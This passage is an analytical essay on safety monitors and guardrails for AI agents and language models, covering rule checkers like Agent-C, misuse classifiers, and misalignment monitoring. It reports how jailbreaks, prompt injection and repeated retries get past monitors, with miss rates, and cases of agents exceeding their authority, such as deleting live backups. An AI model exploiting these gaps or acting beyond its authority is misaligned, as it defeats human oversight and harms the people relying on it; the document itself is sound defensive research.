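| Refund the order to "paypal_9497703" | The order shows a credit card, and the name does not contain "gift_card" | Block |
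| Transfer the customer to a person | Neither rule restricts this tool | Allow |

With Agent-C in place, the agent did refuse the PayPal refund and passed the case to a person.

The checker keeps a trace of every tool call so far, with its inputs, its output and the relevant database values just before it ran. When the agent proposes a call, the checker provisionally adds it to the trace, translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas, and gives them to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. The call runs only if the solver finds that they can. If the solver reaches its two-minute limit without an answer, the checker blocks the call, so this kind of checker failure reduces the agent's freedom.

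After blocking a call, the software tries to get a better one. If it can access the model's token probabilities, it deletes the offending part and lets the model write it again, with a penalty on repeating the mistake. With commercial models that do not expose these probabilities, it asks for the whole call again. After a set number of failures, it sends the model an error message listing possible reasons.

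Retries are less dangerous with Agent-C than with a monitor that errs at random. Agent-C applies the same rules to the same call every time, so an agent can't get a blocked call through just by repeating it. However, if the rules wrongly permit a harmful call, Agent-C will allow it every time.

Some rules require a future action, such as closing every file the agent opens. An open file does not yet break this rule, so the solver checks whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy it. This check resembles the Simplex test for a recoverable state, but a Simplex system also has a fallback that can carry out the recovery. If the model stops early, Agent-C has no component to close the file and can only record that the session ended in an error. Its guarantee is therefore most useful for rules that forbid an action until some condition holds.

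Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace satisfies the rules and Agent-C returns a new tool call, the trace with that call added also satisfies them. The proof assumes that no other process changes the data the tools use. In a real shop, an employee might refund an order between the agent's check and its own refund call, and the customer would be paid twice. Engineers can prevent this by locking the order's record from the check until the call finishes, but the guarantee then also depends on the lock working correctly.

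### What the rules achieved in tests

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), an earlier system, uses a simpler language that people without training in logic can read. Each rule has a trigger, a set of conditions and a response. For example, the trigger might be a money transfer, the condition that the recipient is not a family member, and the response a request for the user's approval. The other responses are to stop the agent, to make the model reconsider its plan, or to run an action that the developer chose in advance. The last of these is closest to a Simplex fallback, although the language does not require the developer to verify the action.

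Wang and colleagues report that their rules intercepted over 90% of unsafe programs from a coding agent. In response to risky instructions, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The share rises to 91% when two categories of bug are excluded because inspection showed that the agent had not written those bugs. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let those run.

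The rules flagged all 26 programs that visited risky websites, because a rule can check an address against a list. They flagged only 3 of the 25 programs in a category for side-channel vulnerabilities, which let an attacker infer secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes. Such flaws are not as obvious in a program's text as a web address is.

The results were cleaner for a simulated household robot, which carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category without rules and none in any of the ten categories with them. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of objects that may get wet, and it alone prevented 96 hazards. Because the list names what is allowed, any object nobody thought of is forbidden. In eight driving scenarios, the rules kept the car within the law every time.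 Evaluating the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds for the coding agent and the robot, whose runs averaged 25 and 10 seconds.

Agent-C improves on AgentSpec by letting rules refer to the tools' data, such as the payment method on an order. Kamath and colleagues compared the two on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline. An agent using the open model Qwen3-32B followed the policy in 38% of the shop tasks without a guardrail, 84% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. The table shows how Agent-C affected the agents' usefulness and the harm they caused.

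| Model and setting | Tasks completed within policy, without → with Agent-C | Attacks that caused harm, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 76.5% → 80.5% | 29.4% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0% → 43.5% | 11.8% → 0% |
| GPT-5, shop | 71.0% → 73.6% | 3.9% → 0% |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.0% → 42.8% | 2.0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 25.5% → 53.3% | 13.7% → 0% |
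| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3% → 35.8% | 5.9% → 0% |

The theorem predicts the perfect compliance score, because the test measures compliance with the policies that the checker enforces. The harm figures are more informative, because Kamath and colleagues listed the malicious calls for each attack by hand. Each setting had only 17 attacks, so 29.4% means five succeeded.

Every attack also had a goal that the policy already forbade. The test therefore shows that the rules stop known kinds of misconduct, but it cannot reveal harms that the policy omits.

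The gain in completed tasks is more surprising, since guardrails usually make agents less useful. Part of the gain comes from the measure, which gives no credit for a task if the agent broke a rule. The checker also helps directly by giving the agent another chance to find a permitted way to do the task. With Qwen3-32B, the checker raised the average time for an ordinary task from 333 seconds to 480.

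### Proving a policy in advance and forecasting violations

Agent-C runs its solver while the agent is working. The system described in *VeriGuard* (2025) instead generates a policy as program code and formally verifies it before the agent starts, leaving only a light check at run time. Simplex engineers divide the work similarly when they calculate a fallback's recoverable region at design time. In their May 2026 position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem and colleagues write that VeriGuard cuts the success rate of attacks almost to zero without substantially reducing task success.

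A verified policy can still intervene too late if it checks only the next action. *ProbGuard* (2025), originally called Pro2Guard and developed by a team that includes the AgentSpec researchers, adds a forecast. It sorts an agent's circumstances into a limited set of states and learns from past runs how often each state leads to each of the others. This produces a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

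Suppose a kitchen robot is holding a metal fork beside an open microwave. In past runs, it put the fork inside 20% of the time, and once the fork was inside, it switched the microwave on 50% of the time. The risk of a violation is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. If the operator has set a limit of 5%, the monitor intervenes while the fork is still in the robot's hand.

ProbGuard improved safety while preserving task performance in tests with household robots and self-driving cars. Its risk estimates have a statistical guarantee that they are probably close to the true values, given enough sampled runs. The guarantee assumes that future runs resemble the sampled ones, and a new version of the model or a determined attacker can break that assumption. The chain predicts what the agent will do if nobody intervenes, as Karnik and Bansal's forecast does for text, so it does not show whether a fallback could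 still prevent the violation.

### Three kinds of safety at three different times

Bensalem and colleagues regard systems such as AgentSpec and Agent-C as real progress but argue that no single guardrail can certify an agent as safe. In their main example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, bring water if needed, and leave residents alone during rest periods. A monitor can check the robot's plan against the caregiver's request and the home's policies before the robot moves. But whether the robot may enter Room 15 depends on what is happening there, and in the example a clinical procedure has closed the room. The risk of hitting a resident in the corridor depends on how both the robot and the resident move, and that information does not exist until the robot is moving.

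They therefore propose three layers, which check the plan, the surroundings and the movement. Each layer has a contract under which, if its assumption holds, it delivers a guarantee with a certain probability. The guarantee of one layer supplies the assumption of the next. The probability that the whole system is safe is

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

where U means that the plan is acceptable, O that the robot may act in its present surroundings, and F that its movements are safe. With the paper's illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the product is 0.857, so about one plan in seven fails somewhere.

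Each layer deals with a different danger, so all three have to work. Extra layers do not add chances to catch the same mistake. If failing sensors reduce the middle layer's value to 0.783, the product of the three values falls to 0.714. Making the other two layers perfect would raise it only to 0.783.

The same paper calculates P(safe) in a second way, and the results do not agree. It assumes that the layers fail 5%, 10% and 8% of the time, that each pair fails together 2% of the time and that all three fail together 0.4% of the time. The standard formula for overlapping events then gives

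1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08) + (3 × 0.02) − 0.004 = 0.826

Bensalem and colleagues give both 0.826 and 0.857 as the exact value of the same quantity. The inputs conflict, because these failure rates imply a middle value of about 0.916, not 0.94.

They also give 0.830 as a lower bound on safety, but it is an upper bound, because it is the same sum without the final subtraction. Anyone who used it to certify a robot would overstate the robot's safety. Their simplest bound, which assumes that failures never coincide, is valid and gives 1 − 0.23 = 0.77.

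These errors do not affect the product formula, but they show how much a certificate depends on the rates used to compute it. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate those rates for language-model agents. Each step of a run depends on the previous ones, so the usual statistical methods do not apply. Several layers may also rely on the same model and fail for the same reason.

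Bensalem and colleagues' proof that three layers are necessary also establishes less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that a design with fewer layers must either omit a check or perform it internally at a later time, and they count the second kind of design as having three layers. The proof therefore supports running checks at three different times, which a single program could do. Bensalem and colleagues reply that hidden boundaries make a system harder to audit. That is a good engineering reason to separate the layers, but it does not make separation logically necessary.

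The division also fits robots better than software agents. Bensalem and colleagues assign Agent-C to the layer that checks plans before any observation of the world, but the refund rule depends on a payment record that the checker reads at the time of the call. A refund also has no equivalent of the robot's continuous movement. The argument's useful point for software agents is that a monitor cannot certify a fact before the information exists, so approving a whole plan in advance does not remove the need to check each call.

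### How much of Simplex carries over

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for machines such as cars and drones, in which Simplex protects the machine during operation. Zheng and colleagues do not expect engineers to prove a large model correct as a whole. They would concentrate on parts whose correct behaviour is exactly defined, such as the interface that turns camera images into a list of objects and positions, or the constraints on what the machine may do next.

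Even this plan relies on measurement as well as proof. A monitor may need a threshold for how uncertain the vision system can be before the fallback should take over. Engineers find this threshold by testing, because no formal specification supplies it, and Zheng and colleagues state that the resulting thresholds are empirical evidence, not formal guarantees. A monitor with verified logic will still switch too late if its threshold is too high.

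*ADMITBench*, the benchmark for industrial advice, borrows Simplex's separation of model and checker but not its guarantees. A proposed action must pass all five checks, which cover the completeness of the record, the evidence, the understanding of the hazard, the authority to act and the predicted physical consequences. A model might correctly diagnose a cooling fault in a reactor and still fail because it relied on a suspect flow reading or exceeded its authority. Holding, asking for verification and referring the decision to a person all count as valid actions.

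The benchmark evaluates proposals offline, so it has no switch or fallback. A pass shows only that one proposal satisfied one version of a plant profile that people wrote. Agent-C does control what runs, but it also guarantees only compliance with rules that people wrote.

### Harms that the rules do not describe

Many harms cannot be written as a condition on a tool call. Without using a tool, an agent can insult a customer, give dangerous advice or promise a refund that it never issues. Even when an agent causes harm through a tool, the call may look normal.

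*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu) describes an agent that has to free space on a backup disk. The agent finds a folder named "/backups/active/", takes "active" to mean that backups are being compiled there, and deletes the contents. The folder actually held the restore points for the live database, which were the company's only means of recovering from a disk failure. A rules engine allows the deletion because the command is well formed and the agent has permission to run it. He and Yu propose that a panel of language models judge the purpose of each change, which gives up proof in exchange for wider coverage.

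Advocates of exact rules can partly answer this by noting that a rule can limit the consequences of an action without establishing the agent's intent. For example, an operator could require a fresh copy of a folder before any deletion, using the same kind of ordering rule that requires identification before a refund. The checker would not need a definition of "active", and the operator could restore anything deleted by mistake. Similarly, a cap on daily refunds limits the loss from misjudged refunds of every kind. This approach suits agents whose serious effects pass through a few tools and can be undone or capped, but it does not help with a chatbot whose harmful output is the text itself.

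Rules can also depend on information that the untrusted model supplies. Some actions in the τ-bench tests need the customer's consent, and Kamath and colleagues added a tool that the agent calls to record this consent in the trace. The checker can therefore guarantee that the agent logged a confirmation before acting, but not that the customer gave one. Verifying the customer's consent would require interpreting the conversation, which rules on tool calls are meant to avoid.

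### Cheaper proofs and the choice of rule

Another obstacle to formal methods has been the labor they require. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Language models that write proofs could reduce that work. If a small trusted program can check the proofs, nobody has to trust the model that wrote them.

Simplex requires engineers to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, so the design would be more practical for ordinary software if proofs were easier to produce. The soundness theorem for Agent-C covers an algorithm on paper, but a machine-written proof could cover the code that runs, including the parts that read tool calls and query the database. Engineers could also verify the tools, for example by proving that the refund program never pays the same claim twice.

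A proof shows that a program meets a stated requirement, but someone still has to choose the requirement. The refund rule shows how easily that requirement can fall short of the policy it is meant to enforce. The shop's policy permits refunds to "an existing gift card", which Kamath and colleagues explain as one in the customer's account. Their printed rule tests only whether the name of the payment method contains "gift_card", not whether the card exists or whose it is. The refund tool may check this separately, but if it doesn't, a verified checker would approve a refund to a stranger's card while correctly enforcing the rule.

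Language models can also draft the rules, with mixed results so far. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's policies, and an agent using its version scored the same as one using the handwritten rules, although only on ordinary tasks, not on attacks. Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, on more varied hazards. Its rules caught 87% of risky programs and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. Some rules were too narrow or too broad. For example, one protected only the sensitive files named in the examples, and another, written in response to a warning about spills, forbade the robot to pour anything, even water for a houseplant. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a solver cannot detect them because each of these rules is logically sound.

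Zheng and colleagues therefore treat a generated rule as a hypothesis to test against documents, observed behaviour and human review. If proofs were easy to produce, they would help with part of this work, because engineers could check a detailed set of rules against a short, general requirement. Trying to prove that no refund ever reaches someone else's account would expose the gap in the gift card rule, but engineers would first have to think of asking for that proof.

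## The case for statistical monitors without proof

When a model explains how to make a poison, the monitor has no tool call to check and no exact rule to enforce. The leading AI companies handle such cases with classifiers whose error rates they measure. They keep the monitor separate from the model, as Simplex does, but instead of trying to verify it, they test it heavily, add other monitors, and act against users who keep trying to get around the monitors.

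### Why each barrier can be imperfect

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July, sets out the main argument. Severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so developers can place safeguards along the whole chain, and an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single harmful answer that the safeguards miss, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with troubleshooting. It expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model.

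Suppose a project needs ten harmful answers, and a monitor blocks 80% of the requests for them, with each error independent of the others. The chance that all ten get through at the first attempt is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. A real attacker would retry, needing about 50 attempts on average, 40 of which the monitor would block. But the provider can treat those blocks as evidence against the account. If it closes the account at the tenth block, the chance that the attacker collects all ten answers first is about one in 600.

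Retries are more dangerous when a single success is enough to cause harm, as in the earlier example of an agent that repeats a blocked action. The chain argument is therefore much stronger for building a weapon than for deleting a database, which takes one command.

The calculation also assumes that the provider can link the attempts to one person and that the monitor's errors are independent. A universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that works across many prohibited requests, breaks the second assumption, because an attacker who has one does not face an independent 80% chance of failure at every step. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore concentrate their testing on universal jailbreaks. OpenAI also trains the model's own refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request.

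### A cheap screen that escalates

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates training examples for the classifiers from a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content is allowed. The original 2025 version added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which made it hard to deploy. The new version reduces computing costs in three steps.

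The researchers first replaced the older system's two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer, with a single exchange classifier that reads both. The old answer classifier did not read the prompt, and a reply such as "yes, double the amount" cannot be understood without the question. The exchange classifier checks the prompt, then judges the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. It found harmful exchanges more reliably than the pair but used 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

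Anthropic then put a classifier about a third of the size in front of the larger one. This screen reads all traffic, and the larger classifier decides whether to refuse the exchanges that the screen flags. Since a false alarm from the screen only triggers a second check, Anthropic can set it to flag far more than it could if every flag meant a refusal. In tests, the screen passed about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier. If the larger classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, the two together use an average of about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units.

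The whole system used less compute than the single exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a factor of three to the newer larger classifier and its more efficient software, so the cascade accounts for a little less than a factor of two. The cascade cannot catch anything the screen misses, because an exchange that the screen passes never reaches the larger classifier.

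### Reading the model's activations

The last step replaced the screen with a linear probe, a very small activation classifier. For each token, the probe multiplies the model's activations a by learned weights w and adds a constant b. It converts the result into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model has already computed the activations, so the probe has little left to do. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on every layer, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

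Such a probe is hard to train because each label covers a whole exchange. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one later becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% on the shared paragraph. The labels for BarrierSteer had the same weakness. Cunningham and colleagues reduce the problem by giving each token's error more weight the higher the probe already scores that token for harm. This gives almost no weight to the harmless opening but still heavily penalises a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd token is not enough to flag an answer.

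The probe beat the small screening classifier and almost matched the larger one on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people are paid to attack the system. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe's errors overlapped less with the text classifiers' errors than the text classifiers' errors did with each other, so combining a probe with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers.

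In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them. For those, the software computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

and refuses if the result is too high. The probe therefore remains part of the decision after it has raised the alarm.

| System | Computing cost, with the older pair at 100% | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
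|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In a month-long shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service, the final system ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. This is far below the original 2025 version's 0.38%, but the older pair in the table refused only 0.073%, and the cascade refused less than the final system. The probe's clearest benefit is that it uses a fortieth of the single exchange classifier's compute.

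The evidence on robustness is encouraging but more limited. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. None of their attacks got it to answer all eight at that level.

One discovery is too few to rank the systems. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 discoveries on average, and testers would find one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the older pair's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. Testers in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the cascade, but expert testers outside it later found some after substantial effort. Unlike a proof, a test that finds no jailbreak therefore depends on who was looking and for how long.

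### Pausing an answer to check it

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also uses a cheap alarm followed by a stronger check. The two more capable models in the family, Sol and Terra, run with activation classifiers trained separately for each model. In higher-risk uses, the sequence is:

1. The activation classifiers look for patterns which suggest that the model may be about to produce harmful content.
2. If they find one, the software stops sending text to the user.
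3. A separate check determines whether the content is in fact harmful.
4. The software blocks the answer if the check confirms the harm, and otherwise resumes sending it.

Karnik and Bansal's filter also forecasts harmful text from activations, but it responds by altering them, which can turn a good answer into a strange one. OpenAI uses its forecast only to decide when to look more closely, so a wrong forecast briefly delays the answer but doesn't change it.

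OpenAI also scans every conversation with all three models. A fast topic classifier checks whether the content concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a language model called a safety reasoner classifies the response by threat type and blocks it if the risk is high enough. The topic classifier has an easier job than Anthropic's screen, because it can recognise that a conversation is about viruses without judging whether the conversation is dangerous.

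The system card reports recall, the share of harmful examples that the monitors catch, on a deliberately difficult test set.

| Subject | Prompts caught | Answers caught | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

We can use these figures to roughly test the layered argument. The overall figures are higher than those for prompts or answers alone, which suggests that they count an example as caught if the system flags either one. If errors on prompts and answers were independent, the system would miss 25.1% × 20.2%, or about 5%, of the cybersecurity examples, but it missed 19.4%. In biology it missed 5.2%, compared with about 1.3% if errors were independent. Checking both the prompt and the answer helped much less than multiplying the miss rates would suggest, probably because the same examples are hard to catch in both checks.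 The model's refusals and the account checks may overlap less with the monitors, but the card has no figure for that.

OpenAI does not report a false-alarm rate for this test, but it says Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. It acknowledges that this inconveniences harmless users, who can retry a prompt on a less capable model.

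### Judging the account as well as the answer

The next barrier detects patterns across conversations. When an account reaches a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it for closer automated review, and sometimes for human review. Repeated attempts to chain software exploits, for example, count against an account even if the monitor blocked each one. OpenAI can then block more strictly, restrict access to biological or cyber capabilities, ask the user to apply for a trusted-access programme, or suspend or ban the account. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

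Account checks use repeated failures as evidence, as in the earlier calculation with ten blocks. They also let the answer monitors be strict by default, since verified security researchers and biologists can apply for looser limits. OpenAI calls account enforcement a coarse tool because defenders and attackers often do similar work.

OpenAI tested the combined safeguards by spending more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. It then measured the most effective one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, about as many as it normally does. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it solved none, though this last result applies only to that jailbreak.

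The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also attacked the safeguards and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some of them worked throughout long tasks. The testers had more access than a real attacker, including the safety reasoner's written reasoning and immediate feedback on the classifiers' labels. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. These results are the most serious evidence against the chain argument for cybersecurity, because a jailbreak that lasts through a long task removes many barriers at once.

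OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a biology test of the company's next major model by SecureBio, an outside evaluator. Astra and its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Every classifier with an adjustable threshold has this trade-off between blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones, although here the model changed as well.

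### Monitoring what the model does unprompted

Misuse filters are designed for cases where the danger comes from the user, but an agent can also cause harm while working for an honest user, by misreading an instruction or exceeding its authority. OpenAI judged this a serious risk for Astra, released in September 2026, because Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company added misalignment monitoring to all external uses of Astra that involve tools, at "significant compute cost".

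The monitor reads the conversation, the agent's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before it answers or acts). It looks for signs that the agent is acting outside the user's instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes nobody requested. If it detects a potentially severe problem, it can pause or end the conversation.

The monitor runs alongside the agent, which doesn't wait for the monitor's result before acting. An action may therefore finish before the monitor flags it, and OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, notes that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. This design can cut short a long series of harmful actions but may act too late to prevent a single fast one. Some requests to OpenAI's programming interface lack the information that links them into one conversation. For those,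 the monitor can send an alert but cannot stop the agent automatically.

After a pause, Astra can regain control only if a person allows it, as in some Simplex systems. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users to compare the findings with what they had asked for, and to leave the task stopped if they are unsure. The monitor stays active if they continue. On phones, and for customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, the conversation ends instead of pausing.

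OpenAI gives no error rates in its descriptions of this monitor, but it does report that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra writes shorter and less informative reasoning. OpenAI treats the monitor as a second layer behind the model's own training, which had also improved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the model rarely misbehaves, a monitor that catches only some of the remaining cases still reduces the total, but OpenAI would need to publish a miss rate to show by how much.

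### An action classifier with published error rates

Anthropic has published such rates for Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, Claude Code used to ask permission before it ran a command or changed a file, and users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic worried that people had stopped reading them. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement in which a classifier decides whether to approve actions.

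Auto mode first sorts actions with ordinary rules. Tools that only read or search need no further approval, and neither do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse. Everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. The classifier first applies a fast yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model checks it again, writing out its reasoning before it decides.

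The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not mislead the classifier. It also removed the results that tools return, because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. A separate probe scans those results before the agent reads them.

| Measure | Fast filter alone | Filter followed by reasoning |
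|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step cut the number of harmless actions blocked from about 850 to about 40, but it also let through more of the dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

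In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Rules such as those in Agent-C check only conditions that a program can decide, so they don't involve judging consent. Auto mode does involve judging consent, which lets it cover far more situations but also leads to errors like these.

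When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands control to a person, or ends the session if nobody is there. The limit reduces the retry problem but does not remove it. If an agent kept proposing harmful actions and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, there would be a 43% chance that one got through before the third block.

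### Better than the person it replaced

The best argument for auto mode is that it blocks more dangerous commands than human review, the alternative that people actually use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not change.

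The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than programmers who were. Even so, the gap is large and weakens the idea that human approval is a safe default. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is less convincing because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

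In another test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models through planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. But the baseline success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%, so the test could reveal little about how much the monitor helped.

Auto mode's miss rate also varies widely with the test. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI safety, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary account, summarises a much harsher stress test, whose 128 scenarios varied in how many objects a command could affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier,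 but auto mode also missed 70.3% of the excessive actions that were of a type it sends to the classifier.

These results are consistent because each describes a different mixture of actions. But they mean the monitor has no single miss rate that a company could quote the way an engineer quotes a stopping distance for a set of brakes. A company has to choose tests that resemble real use and repeat them when the model, its users or their tasks change.

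### Where the laboratories draw the line

The companies do not present these monitors as sufficient by themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that its misalignment monitoring "cannot replace good alignment" and may sometimes stop legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Cunningham and colleagues write that no defence is perfectly robust.

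On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim is to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Amodei also delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the delay. Amodei also called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, and for independent evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to employees'. Such testing would matter especially for statistical monitors, because the companies that sell the models currently produce most of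 the published error rates.

The release pause is consistent with relying on measurement if a company will hold back a model when the measurements are not good enough. The acceptable miss rate also depends on what the model can do. If a new model makes each missed answer ten times as harmful, its filter has to miss a tenth as many to keep the expected harm the same. In the braking example, an engineer could calculate how much earlier a faster car had to brake, but no comparable formula connects a model's capabilities to the filter it needs. A company therefore has to estimate the danger, test the filter and decide how much risk to accept.

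## The case that the design does not carry over to language

The main promise of Simplex is that safety follows from a small verified part, however the rest behaves. A company that chooses an acceptable miss rate for its filter has given up this promise, and sceptics argue that engineers cannot recover it for language. Some of these sceptics come from the same tradition as Simplex. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend surrounding AI components with monitors, which they call "guards". They doubt only that guards can provide assurance, meaning explicit and justified reasons for confidence, when the component is a general-purpose language model.

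### No equations for a reader

Bloomfield and Rushby start from the principle that anything which interacts effectively with part of the world needs a model of that part. They mainly distinguish guards whose own model depends on machine learning from guards whose model does not. A drone that must stay inside a block of airspace needs no machine learning in its guard, because a conventional navigation system can measure its position and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. A self-driving car's guard needs the positions of other road users, which usually come from neural networks whose accuracy nobody can certify.

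A monitor can miss a danger if it relies on the same faulty perception as the system it checks. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona detected a pedestrian wheeling a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, so it never correctly predicted where she was heading. A guard that checked the car's planned path against the software's perception of the road would have found nothing wrong.

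Monitoring a chatbot is harder, because the effect of a paragraph depends on its reader. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a model asked to rewrite a text. The user may be a non-native speaker who wants clearer English, or a plagiarist. If the text is the same in both cases, a monitor that reads only the text must classify both the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them. A better classifier would not help, because the text does not contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

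The best reply is that Simplex can assume the worst case instead of predicting everything about the plant. The braking calculation, for example, used only the worst acceleration available to the car. A monitor for text can similarly assume the worst about the reader, and treat a working procedure for making a nerve agent as harmful whoever asks for it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's weapons filters do roughly this. The assumption does little harm when few people have a legitimate need for the answer, and a trusted-access programme can act as an extra sensor by checking who those people are. But the same assumption would block much ordinary use if the monitor applied it to questions about medicines, locks or persuasive writing, so the reply works only for a narrow range of catastrophic subjects.

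Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to narrow the task. A shuttle bus on its own track needs no sophisticated perception, so engineers can verify its guard. Similarly, the developer of a language model that only handles refunds can list what might go wrong. The maker of a general-purpose model can't, because the hazards depend on how each customer uses it. They conclude that general constraints built into such a model's guards cannot provide assurance. They ask developers to supply programming hooks that let builders of specific applications add their own guards, which is close to what Agent-C does.

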